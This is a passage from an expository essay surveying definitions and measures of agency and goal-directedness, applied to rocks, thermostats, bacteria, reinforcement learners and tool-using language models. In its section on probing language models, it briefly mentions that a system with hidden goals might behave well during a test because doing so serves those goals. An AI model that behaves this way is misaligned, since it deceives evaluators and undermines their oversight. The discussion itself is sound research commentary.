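The observer also has to choose the variables. If she left the cheese out of the graph, the mouse would seem to want to be in a particular square. If she left out the mouse's choice, its position would seem to be the decision. The procedure can miscount agents. It counts a person and a robot that share a utility function as one agent. If two people's choices affect only each other's utility, it may fail to recognise one of them as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on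 the frame in which someone models the system.

### How well does a goal predict?

MacDermott, one of Kenton's co-authors, later criticised the causal definition with other colleagues. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. The cheese's location can be an ordinary variable, which the mouse observes before each choice, or a mechanism, which it learns about over many trials. The causal structure is essentially the same in both cases, but Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only when the location is labelled a mechanism.

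MacDermott and colleagues return to Dennett's idea that a goal is worth attributing if it helps to predict behaviour, and they measure how much it helps. The observer first picks out the system's decisions and a utility function they might be serving. She then needs a prediction of what something with that utility function would do. It would be too strict to predict perfect choices, since real agents make mistakes. She therefore considers every level of success the system could have and, for each level, the most random policy that reaches it. For a single decision, these policies have the form

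π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d in situation s)

where a higher β means more reliable pursuit of the goal and a β of 0 means choosing at random. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n) ]

where n is the number of options and the average is over what the system really does. It shows how much better the goal predicts the system's choices than random guessing would.

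Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best prediction is that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which corresponds to a β of ln 2. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

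This deals with the zero reward, which is consistent with every behaviour. If all outcomes are equally good, the only prediction is that the mouse chooses at random, so the score is 0 whatever the mouse does. The score is also 0 for any goal that the system cannot affect. Multiplying the utilities by any number except zero, even a negative one, leaves the score unchanged, so a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

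The measure excludes the goal "do exactly this" by leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function. If the function could depend on actions, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. But leaving out too much is also a mistake, because a system may be pursuing something the observer did not think to measure. They treat the score as a measure of evidence, so a low score does not show that a system has no goals.

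An observer with no particular goal in mind can search a whole class of utility functions for the one that predicts best. MacDermott and colleagues tried both methods in a simulated grid where an agent has to get past a cliff in a wind. With a goal region of one square, an optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true goal. When they enlarged the region to three squares, the score fell to 16.8, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. Searching for a utility function gave 34.3 with one square and 33.6 with three. The one-square result was lower than the score for the true goal, presumably because the search does not always find the best utility function. The three-square result stayed high because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted it better than the true one.

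One of their theorems shows how hard it is to tell ends from means by prediction alone. If a system can affect one variable only through another, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the final one. For example, if the mouse on the ice can affect whether it gets cheese only by changing its position, it will look at least as interested in its position as in the cheese. Kenton and colleagues can distinguish the two goals because they break the causal link between position and cheese.

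The score also depends on where a system spends its time. Two policies that differ only in their first move may get very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues could help by showing which goals still predict the system's behavior after its surroundings change. An observer who could run the experiments would do best to combine the two methods.

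### Measurements on language models

These measures mix up having a goal with being good at achieving it. A clumsy mouse that tries hard may score lower than a skilful one that barely tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

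In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the highest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so the model should measure several times. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, and used its errors to simulate the towers it could build. Two blocks chosen at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres. If a model could reach 16.8 centimetres but reaches only 16.2, it has gained 1.2 of a possible 1.8 centimetres over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.67.

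They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and found that most did not use their abilities fully. A common failing was taking too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. Those models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's responses. The method should still apply to newer systems. But the experimenter sets the goal, so the method can show how fully a system pursues that goal, not what else the system might be pursuing.

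Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, report behaviour that is hard to interpret. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids written as text. Its choices got worse as the grids became larger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time.

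The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of its attempts. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key.

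An observer could say that the model wanted the key as well as the goal square, that it wrongly believed it would need the key, or that it had a habit of going to keys. All three explanations fit these results. Kenton and colleagues' approach suggests an experiment: penalize the model for picking up the key, tell it about the penalty, and see whether it stops. Even this experiment might not distinguish a weak desire from a mistaken belief.

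Arghal and colleagues also give general reasons not to rely on behaviour alone. Repeated failure may show a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal, and a system with hidden goals might behave well during a test because doing so serves those goals. The team therefore trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the moves the model was about to make. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. An observer can then judge a move by what the model seems to represent, and may find that a wrong turn was a sensible response to a wrong map.

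However, a probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers would still have to show that altering the map changes the model's moves.

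## What do the models say about the same systems?

Seven systems illustrate most of the disagreements between the models: a rock, a thermostat, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a trained network with fixed weights, an actor-critic learner, a completely paralysed person, and a language model that can use tools.

Four criteria give the same result for all seven systems. All seven maximise some utility function over complete histories. All seven also pass Biehl and Virgo's test if the observer pairs them with a POMDP that has one hidden state and the same reward for every action, because then no observation can change their beliefs and every action is optimal. If having internal states behind a Markov blanket is enough for a stone to qualify, the other six presumably qualify too. None of the seven is AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable.

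The remaining criteria give different verdicts:

- Utility: one simple utility function explains what the system does in many situations where it could have done something else.
- Feedback: signals from a goal correct behaviour that the system itself powers, as in early cybernetics.
- Empowerment: the system's actions can affect what it later senses.
- Self-maintenance: the system produces itself and regulates its exchanges with its environment by its own norms, as Barandiaran and colleagues require.
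- Planning: the system chooses by modelling the consequences of its possible actions, which is the narrow criterion from active inference.
- Prediction: a goal predicts the system's behaviour better than a set of reflexes does, which is how Orseau and colleagues separate agents from devices.
- Adaptation: the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects, as Kenton and colleagues require.

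In the table, a dagger (†) marks a verdict that the criterion's own proponents give for that system or a very similar one. The other verdicts follow from the definitions, and some are debatable.

| System | Utility | Feedback | Empowerment | Self-maintenance | Planning | Prediction | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | no | no† | no | no | no | no† | no† |
| Thermostat | depends on the outcomes considered | yes | yes | no | no | borderline† | no†, but yes with its designers† |
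| Bacterium | yes | yes | yes | yes† | no | borderline | depends on the mechanism |
| Frozen network | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | yes† | no†, but yes with its training† |
| Actor-critic learner | yes | yes | yes | no | borderline | yes | two agents or one† |
| Paralysed person | no choices to observe | only inside her body | almost none | not in being nursed† | yes | no useful evidence | no, unless a device reads her decisions |
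| Language model with tools | depends on the prompt | yes | yes | no† | unclear | yes | unclear |

### A rock and a thermostat

A rock fails every test in the table because it has no output that could have been different. It is still easy to invent goals for it. For example, Abel and colleagues suggest that its goal could be to convince all observers that it is a rock.

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, an example from Kenton and colleagues, is a slightly harder case. It keeps the flow at zero whatever the water pressure, so it is trivially a good regulator under Virgo and colleagues' definition, as a doorstop is. Kenton and colleagues exclude it because it would stay the same size in a wider pipe. But they also let an observer count the process that created a system as part of it, so the result can depend on how the rock got there. If a plumber picked the rock to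 fit the pipe, the plumber and the rock together would pass, because the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe. If the rock rolled in by accident, there is no such process to include.

The criteria are more evenly split on the thermostat. According to Orseau and colleagues, Dennett describes it as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case. In early cybernetics it is purposeful because it corrects its own errors, but only if the system includes the heater, since a switch on a wall does not supply the energy that warms the room.

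Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would not adapt if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard it as an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

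Barandiaran and colleagues do not discuss thermostats, but their reasons for excluding other machines apply. They hold that a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside is not a model of agency, and the thermostat's target of 20 degrees is such a norm. They would probably also deny that the thermostat is an individual. In their view, what counts as part of a clock depends on an observer who wants to measure time, and a thermostat's parts likewise form a unit only for people who want to control a room's temperature.

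### A bacterium

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When its motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When some of the motors switch to clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, ending up pointed in a roughly random direction. To find sugar, the cell compares the current concentration with that of the last few seconds. Receptors on its surface respond to the current concentration, while slower chemical changes to the receptors record the earlier one. If the concentration is rising, the motors switch less often and the run lasts longer.

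This is enough to climb a gradient. Suppose the cell is in a channel so narrow that it can only swim towards the sugar or away from it, at 20 micrometres per second. Runs towards the sugar last 1.5 seconds on average, runs away from it last 1 second, and the two directions are equally common. For every 2.5 seconds of swimming, the cell gains 30 micrometres and loses 20, so it approaches the sugar at an average of 4 micrometres per second. It does this without any representation of where the sugar is. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium has no access to its own movements through space, only to one intensity that rises and falls.

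The measure of Orseau and colleagues seems to place the bacterium next to the thermostat, because the rule "tumble less when sugar is increasing" is about as short as the goal "get to where there is more sugar". Barandiaran and colleagues rank the bacterium much higher, and it is the only one of the five cases they compare that they call an agent. Their decisive condition is self-maintenance. Sugar feeds the reactions that build the cell's membrane, receptors and flagella, so swimming towards sugar helps the cell maintain itself. Sugar is good for the cell and poison is bad for it because of their effects on those reactions, regardless of any observer. Current machines depend on people for their parts and repairs, so on this account even the most capable robot ranks below a bacterium.

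Barandiaran and colleagues count the cell's swimming as agency. They do not count molecules drifting through its membrane, even if this benefits the cell, because the cell is not the source of the exchange.

The kind of swimming matters too. Barandiaran and colleagues' example is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. But *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it cannot digest, because its receptors respond to the molecules themselves, not to what they do for the cell. In that case, swimming is connected to survival through the cell's ancestors, which usually found food that way. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about behaviour that helps an organism but works independently of the rest of it, like a reflex.

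The same difference determines whether a bacterium passes the adaptation test. If the sugar stopped being nourishing, a bacterium whose swimming depended on its metabolism would stop swimming towards it and so pass. A bacterium that responded to the molecules themselves would keep swimming towards them, and only natural selection could change that rule, over many generations. Counting evolution as part of this bacterium would be like counting the designers as part of the thermostat, so it would fail.

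Researchers disagree about whether biology needs the concept of agency. *Biological agency* (2024) argues that complex feedback mechanisms, which evolve by natural selection, explain the same phenomena better than agency does, and that there is no empirical evidence that the "agency perspective" could advance experimental research. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that explaining purposeful systems, from protocells to people, requires concepts such as norms, intentions and reasons. An essay in Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that biologists such as Ernst Mayr and Jacques Monod accepted that living things are goal-directed, and raises the question of whether the concept of agency can be scientifically productive.

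The critics seem right that the biological account doesn't help predict the bacterium's behavior, since its receptors and motors already explain where it will swim. But the account does give a reason for saying that sugar is good for the cell, which could be worth having even if it never leads to an experiment.

### A frozen network

AlphaGo's policy network takes a Go board position as input and assigns a probability to each possible move. Its weights don't change after training. Orseau and colleagues say the network strongly invites an intentional description, but Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy is generally not an agent once it is frozen, and that the agent is the training process.

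Suppose the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory wins. The network would keep surrounding territory and lose, but training under the new rules would produce a network that gives territory away. It is therefore reasonable to expect the network to try to win under the old rules, but not to adapt to new ones.

Both sides can accept all of this. The network's moves under the new rules would still fit the goal of winning by the old ones. Its failure to adapt therefore seems to be a reason to call it inflexible, not to deny that a goal explains its moves. Abel and colleagues note that even whether it is inflexible depends on which changes in output count as adapting.

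### An actor-critic learner

An actor-critic learner is a reinforcement learning program with two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version that makes one choice at a time. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action it chooses. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the estimate, so it is highest when the estimate equals the reward.

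Suppose going left earns 0.2 and going right earns 0.8, but the critic estimates 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right. The actor goes left and gets a utility of 0.5. The reward is 0.2, so the critic's utility is −0.09. If the critic then lowers its estimate for left to 0.2, the actor switches to right, and the critic observes that right earns 0.8.

To find the agents, an experimenter swaps the outcomes of the two actions. If she prevents the critic from changing its estimates, the actor keeps going right, because it responds only to those estimates. If she lets the critic learn, its estimates change and the actor follows them. The swap therefore affects the critic's rule directly, and the actor's rule only through the critic. Kenton and colleagues' procedure groups decisions by the utilities they serve, so it finds two agents. The actor's goal is high estimates and the critic's goal is accurate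 estimates, so neither pursues reward for its own sake.

A coarser graph leaves out the estimates and both utilities, keeping only the action, the state it leads to and the reward. The choice of action now responds directly to changes in the effects of actions, and the procedure finds a single agent whose utility is the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both graphs as accurate descriptions of the same program.

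The choice of graph can lead to a wrong conclusion about what the program is trying to influence. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a plausible way to draw it in which the critic is an agent but the actor is not. The usual analysis of that graph implies that the program is not trying to influence the state or the reward, although in any ordinary sense it is. Kenton and colleagues' procedure reveals the error by showing that the actor also makes a decision. But the usual analysis was designed for one agent, so it no longer applies once there are two. The coarse graph gives the expected answer that the program has a reason to influence both the state and the reward.

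The program can also succeed under one description but not the other. Suppose the critic correctly estimates 0.2 for left but wrongly estimates 0 for right. The actor goes left because its estimate is higher, and the critic is right about left. Neither part can raise its own utility given what the other is doing, yet the program earns 0.2 when it could earn 0.8. Practical programs reduce this risk by sometimes trying actions that the critic rates poorly. Calling the program a single agent that pursues reward is therefore a good description only if it explores enough.

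The biological criterion excludes the actor, the critic and the program as a whole. Engineers chose what the actor and the critic should maximise, and Barandiaran and colleagues specifically exclude systems that only optimise a function fixed from outside.

### A paralysed person

Suppose a woman cannot move any voluntary muscle, but she thinks clearly, has preferences about what happens to her and can plan what she would do if she could move. She is an agent by criteria based on beliefs, preferences and planning, but she barely qualifies by the standard of empowerment, because almost nothing she decides affects what she later senses.

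Her behaviour would mislead an observer who did not know she was paralysed. Suppose he thinks she has four options at each step, only one of which serves her goal, and that lying still is one of the other three. After she has lain still for ten steps, the formulas that Orseau and colleagues use in their grid experiments give a probability of about 0.0004 that she is an agent. If he knows that lying still is all she can do, it is certain under both explanations, and the probability stays at one half however long he watches.

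*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) says that a hospital patient being looked after by a nurse is not acting, because the patient is not the source of what happens, even though the result meets the patient's own norms. Barandiaran and colleagues say the same about a kitten being kept warm by its mother. They contrast this with the tremors of Parkinson's disease, where the movement comes from the person but does not follow any norm of hers.

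These verdicts are about particular exchanges with the environment, so they do not settle whether the woman is an agent in other respects. Her body still regulates its temperature. Her thinking might also count, because Barandiaran and colleagues allow that patterns of brain activity can sustain themselves much as a metabolism does.

Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies humans as agents, because people usually change what they do when they learn that their actions have different effects. That reason does not cover someone whose decisions have no effects. Suppose doctors give her a device that reads "yes" or "no" from her brain with 90% accuracy, and that she can hear the result. Her decisions now have effects, so she can pass the adaptation test, and she has up to 0.53 bits of empowerment per answer. It makes more sense to say that she was already an agent and now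 has a way to act than to say that the device made her an agent. This suggests that empowerment measures someone's opportunities better than whether she is an agent.

### A language model with tools

On its own, a language model assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Running the model does not change its weights, and it carries forward only the text so far from one token to the next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Developers can surround the model with software that stores notes, makes it write and check plans, lets it use tools such as a web browser, or connects it to other models.

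Even without tools, the language model has some empowerment, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. If it can produce any of 50,000 tokens, its empowerment over one step is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, compared with 2.3 bits for the robot on an open grid. This high figure means very little, because the model controls only its own text. With tools, it can also affect files, websites and people.

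Barandiaran and Almendros considered it too early to judge whether such systems could act even "as if" they were agents, but models have improved greatly since they wrote. The surrounding software also makes a large difference to what a model can do. A model may fail at a long task because it keeps losing track of its plan, but succeed when the software saves the plan and includes it in the model's input at every step. The model is the same in both cases, so some of the ability to pursue the goal belongs to the whole system and not to the model alone.

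Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, with or without such additions. A language model fails the individuality condition because it does not produce or maintain itself. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the weights, the text being processed or the hardware. The model fails the normativity condition because its goals come from training and prompts, and it would not fall apart if it did badly.

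They concede more on interactional asymmetry, which requires a system to be a source of its own activity. The bare model only responds to prompts, but a model that writes plans and acts on them partly determines what it will do next. The additions help with this condition but leave the other two unmet.

One of their supporting arguments is that a language model detects its mistakes only when prompted to look for them. This was truer of early chatbots than of later reasoning models, which often go back and correct a step unprompted. Their main argument still holds, because the standard of correctness comes from outside the model in both cases.

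They also acknowledge that other philosophical views imply the opposite. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, language models can easily count as agents. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes such systems as "agency without intelligence".

The adaptation test is hard to apply here. The language model's weights are frozen, like the Go network's, but it can respond to a description of changed circumstances. In Arghal and colleagues' grids, the model picked up the key more often when it needed the key to open a door, which looks like adaptation. But the grid's layout was part of the model's input, so one could also say that the model followed the same fixed rule in both cases. As MacDermott and colleagues argued about the mouse and the cheese, the answer depends on whether one treats the layout as an ordinary observation or as a mechanism.

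The result of applying the utility criterion depends on whether the prompt counts as part of the system. If a user first asks the system to book a flight and then to cancel it, two different utility functions explain what the same weights do. The model together with its instructions is therefore a better candidate for having a simple goal than the model alone.

### Four sources of disagreement

Many of these disagreements are about where to draw the system's boundary, and they can disappear once people agree on which system they mean. Someone who calls the thermostat a mere device can still accept that the thermostat and its designers together would adapt to a cooler. The same applies to the Go network and its training, the two descriptions of the actor-critic learner, and the language model with or without its tools.

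Other disagreements remain after the boundary is fixed, because they concern where the goal came from. Early cybernetics and the biological account can give the same description of what a thermostat does and still differ on whether it has a purpose, because someone else chose its target of 20 degrees. No measurement of the thermostat would settle this. If a goal has to come from the system itself, the Go network and the language model are excluded too. The bacterium meets this requirement less clearly than it seems to, since its attraction to chemicals it cannot digest comes from its ancestors' history, not its present needs.

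The disagreement about the frozen network is over counterfactual response, or what a system would do if circumstances were different. Experiments can show how a system responds to a given change, but people still have to decide which changes matter. The Go network responds to every new board position but not to changes in the rules. A human player can adapt to new rules, but only if she finds out about them.

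People who agree on everything else can still disagree about self-maintenance. A robot might set its own targets, plan ahead, and adapt as readily as a person when its actions start to have different effects, yet rely on technicians to supply its power and replace its parts. It could pass every other test in the table but fail the one for self-maintenance.

But Barandiaran and colleagues do not require an agent to have a metabolism. They suggest that a robot might instead sustain a network of habits, each lasting only because of the others and the behaviour they produce together, and they describe this line of research as almost unexplored. Such a robot might meet the biological criterion for agency even though people built and repaired its body.

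## Is there a fact about which systems are agents?

People who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent often turn out to mean different systems or to use different criteria. Abel and colleagues think that some such choice is unavoidable. They argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, much as a passenger's speed is relative to the train or to the ground. A frame consists of four choices:

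- a boundary between the system and its surroundings
- a reference for deciding what causes an action, such as a set of causal variables
- a principle for deciding whether the system is meaningfully pursuing a goal
- a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation

The boundary defines the system, and the other three choices determine whether it counts as an agent. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. If they are right, there is no fact about whether a thermostat is an agent except relative to a given frame.

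Physicists can convert a speed measured from the train into a speed measured from the ground, and the laws of motion are the same in both frames, so neither frame is better. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency. They call their argument purely philosophical, and they don't define a frame mathematically or prove that agency depends on one. The argument therefore rests on four separate claims, one for each choice.

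### Testing the four claims

Abel and colleagues claim that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, and that quantities such as the optimal policy can change with the choice of boundary, as Jiang showed. But a quantity can depend on that choice and still be a fact. A house is taller measured to the top of its chimney than to its roof, and both heights are facts. Similarly, a thermostat and a thermostat together with its designers are two different systems, and one can be an agent when the other is not. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument does not rest on boundaries alone.

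The claim about causal variables is more serious because it can apply to a single system. Abel and colleagues say that in some cases, whether an agent is found depends on which plausible set of variables is used. They rely on Kenton and colleagues, who found two agents in one graph of an actor-critic learner but only one in a coarser graph.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, explain how both graphs can be right. They treat a coarse model as a valid abstraction of a detailed one if two calculations always give the same probabilities. In the first, they change something in the detailed model, work out the result and translate it into the coarse variables. In the second, they translate the change itself and work out its result in the coarse model. They prove that the graph with one agent is a valid abstraction of the graph with two, so the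 graphs describe the same learner at different levels of detail.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a coarse description cannot always create an agent. They call an agent non-trivial if its decision rule changes in response to some change elsewhere. Under two conditions, a coarse decision variable built from parts whose rules never change cannot be a non-trivial agent. Every change in the coarse model must correspond to a possible change in the detailed one, and the coarse model must not lump together different inputs to the decision.

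An observer who lumps different inputs together may think a system has changed its policy when it hasn't. For example, a device with a fixed rule might heat cold, dry rooms but not cold, damp ones. Someone who recorded only the temperature would see it heat cold rooms more often in a dry month, and might think its policy had changed. She could discover her mistake by also recording the humidity.

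Under Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, whether a system is an agent still depends on the choice of utility function and notion of rationality. They show that a group can count as a single agent under one notion of rationality but not another.

Abel and colleagues base their claim about goals on the fact that a reward of zero fits every behaviour, so an observer needs a further principle to separate real goals from empty ones. Scientists also need a further principle, such as simplicity, when they fit a curve to measurements, because infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. Their choice still isn't arbitrary, because the next measurement can show that the curve was wrong. Observers can likewise test the goals they attribute to a system by checking whether those goals predict what it does in new situations. However, no such test can separate two combinations of beliefs and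 goals that always predict the same behaviour.

Abel and colleagues seem right that the difference between learning and following a rule depends partly on the description. People can agree on how a thermostat works and still differ over whether to call it adaptive, but for systems that learn, the problem is more than a choice of words. Suppose a thermostat has a target of 20 degrees and lowers it by half a degree whenever somebody opens a window. If the target is part of its rule, the rule changes with experience. If the target is part of its memory, the thermostat always follows the same rule, which is to heat when the temperature is below the stored number and to lower that number when a window opens. Any learning program can be redescribed this way, as a fixed function from its whole history to its next action or the probabilities of its actions.

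Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They propose an objective condition that every agent must meet, based on three classes of system:

- Class I systems have no memory and preserve the information in their input, so that someone who knew how the system worked could recover the input from the output, apart from noise.
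- Class II systems transform their input irreversibly, and may have memory, but they do so by a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change their own rule as a result of their activity. Only these can be agents.

A system's class also depends on how one describes it. The thermostat that lowers its target belongs in Class III if the target is treated as part of its rule, and in Class II if it is treated as part of its memory. Kagan and colleagues place on/off thermostats in Class I, even though one cannot tell from "on" whether the room is at 12 degrees or 18. That would make sense only if the thermostat's input were just "too cold" or "warm enough". They place "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between fully on and fully off, in Class II. They may have in mind thermostats that have to remember whether they are already heating, but they would need to say so.

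### Does a choice of frame have to be arbitrary?

The conclusion is about any measurement of agency, but the four claims are only about "nearly all" agents, "many" systems or the existence of certain cases. They do give a good reason to always state the frame, since an observer may not know in advance whether it will matter, but they don't show that every verdict changes with the frame. To count a rock as an agent, for example, an observer would have to accept trivial goals, which would make everything else an agent too, or extend the boundary to include something like a plumber who chose the rock.

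Calling a choice arbitrary can mean that the system itself does not determine it, or that there is no reason to prefer one option. The four claims support at most the first, weaker meaning. Abel and colleagues also allow that there may be reasons to prefer one frame, since they ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a candidate.

Later work has made parts of a frame precise. In their paper on plasticity, Abel and colleagues define an agent relative to an interface, which is a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations. Their measures of plasticity and empowerment also depend on the time period and on which alternative agents or environments one considers.

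In a deterministic environment every agent has zero plasticity, because the environment could not have responded differently to the same actions. Abel and colleagues suggest that an agent must have plasticity. If so, and if an observer considers only the actual environment, an unchanged program would stop being an agent when moved from an unpredictable environment to a deterministic one. The observer can avoid this by considering several possible environments, but has to choose which ones.

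*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* comes closer to a formal definition of a frame. It defines an agent relative to what counts as outside the system, how one groups detailed states into objects, how far ahead one looks, and a policy by which the system maintains itself. Given these choices, an agent must be able to stay within a set of safe states, remain a stable object and affect what lies outside it. The paper denies that this relativity is an arbitrary effect of the observer, because the choices specify the level of description. It compares systems only under matching choices. The paper proposes a frame but does not prove that every measure of agency needs one.

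### Boundaries that nobody drew

Many biologists would say that a living system supplies its own frame. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to establish its own individuality, and a cell does this by making its membrane, whether or not anyone observes it. A boundary drawn through the middle of a cell is in the wrong place, because neither half will maintain itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that if an observer can attribute agency wherever she finds a preferred state, the concept no longer distinguishes norms that a system generates from functions that a user imposes.

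An observer still has to choose the variables in which the boundary appears. A cell's membrane shows up in a map of chemical concentrations but might not in a map of temperatures. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) treat the boundary, the scale and the time horizon as parts of an experiment's specification. In simple simulated worlds made of rows of cells, they mark off a region as the possible agent, flip one cell inside it, and record which cells outside change as a result. They then flip a cell outside the region and record which cells inside change.

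LuValle and colleagues suggest that researchers could in future test individuality by checking whether the findings hold across all plausible boundaries. If moving the boundary by one cell reversed the result, the original boundary would look like an artifact of the experiment.

The realist can accept this. A biologist needs the right magnification to see a cell, but her choice of magnification does not create the cell. If ants maintain themselves at one scale and their colony maintains itself at another, the realist can count both as agents. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* similarly looks for laws specific to agents at a coarse-grained level. Someone has to choose that level, but whether the laws hold there is a question of fact.

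The criterion is harder for the realist to justify. A cell's membrane may be evidence that the cell maintains itself, but not that "agent" ought to mean something that maintains itself. Information crossing a boundary doesn't settle this either. LuValle and colleagues construct controllers with identical patterns of information flow, some of which succeed at a task while others fail, so an observer has to know what counts as success to tell them apart.

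### Better and worse frames

A middle position holds that agency is relative to a frame, but facts determine which frames are good. A good frame predicts or compresses a system's behaviour well. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) applies a similar standard to boundaries, which it derives at a given scale instead of assuming. A good boundary lets the environment affect the inside only through the boundary's own variables. A description that is too coarse loses distinctions the system needs for its task, while one that exposes too much detail makes the system process and eventually erase noise that predicts nothing.

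Jørgensen and colleagues test whether it helps to treat a country as an agent. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their countries pollute. Each citizen's utility depends on her own country's pollution and on the world total. The researchers change the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and calculate the resulting pollution with every citizen as a separate player. They then predict that result by treating each country as one player with its own utility function, and compare this prediction with a baseline that assumes pollution stays at its original level.

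| Voting rule | Error when countries are agents | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for their votes' effects on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The researchers used the same kind of model for all three rules, but it worked for only two of them, so whether it was useful to call the countries agents depended on how they made decisions. The model may have failed for the third rule only because the decision-maker was chosen at random. An observer who knew which citizen had been chosen might predict the country's behaviour well.

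The pattern that the coarse model captures is a fact about the voting, even though its usefulness depends on who is predicting. Someone who could calculate what every citizen would do would not need to think of countries as agents, but under the two successful rules the coarse model would still give nearly the same answers as her calculation.

An observer's starting assumptions matter too, but clear evidence can outweigh them. In Orseau and colleagues' grid, an observer who saw a triangle go straight to a balloon would end up undecided only if they had started out thinking devices about a thousand times as likely as agents. For a borderline case like the thermostat, a slight initial preference could decide the matter. It seems right for agency to depend on the observer in this way, so that observers widely agree about clear cases but can disagree about borderline ones.

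In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti give perspective a larger role. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment in order to interact with it again. Since modelling requires internal structure, an atom could be an agent if we treat it as composed of particles, but not if we treat it as elementary. Barzegar and colleagues still regard the question of which systems meet the definition as empirical. Atoms do have parts, so treating them as elementary leaves out structure that is relevant to whether they meet the definition. The example therefore doesn't show that the two perspectives are equally good.

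### More than one criterion

Prediction is only one reason to ask whether something is an agent. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) suggests that a "differentiated theory" of agency might be more productive than a single definition. *a phylogeny of agents*, a forum post that discusses Abel and colleagues' argument, raises the question of what kind of agent an ant colony really is, given that different fields describe it differently. A pluralist can answer that several of these descriptions may be correct, because they serve different purposes.

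Under pluralism, our purpose determines which criterion of agency we use, but whether a system meets that criterion is still a matter of fact. Arguments can go wrong by changing criteria partway through. For example, someone might show that a goal predicts a program's behaviour, conclude that the program is an agent, and then infer that it has needs of its own. This doesn't follow, because a program can pursue a goal predictably without needing anything to stay in existence.

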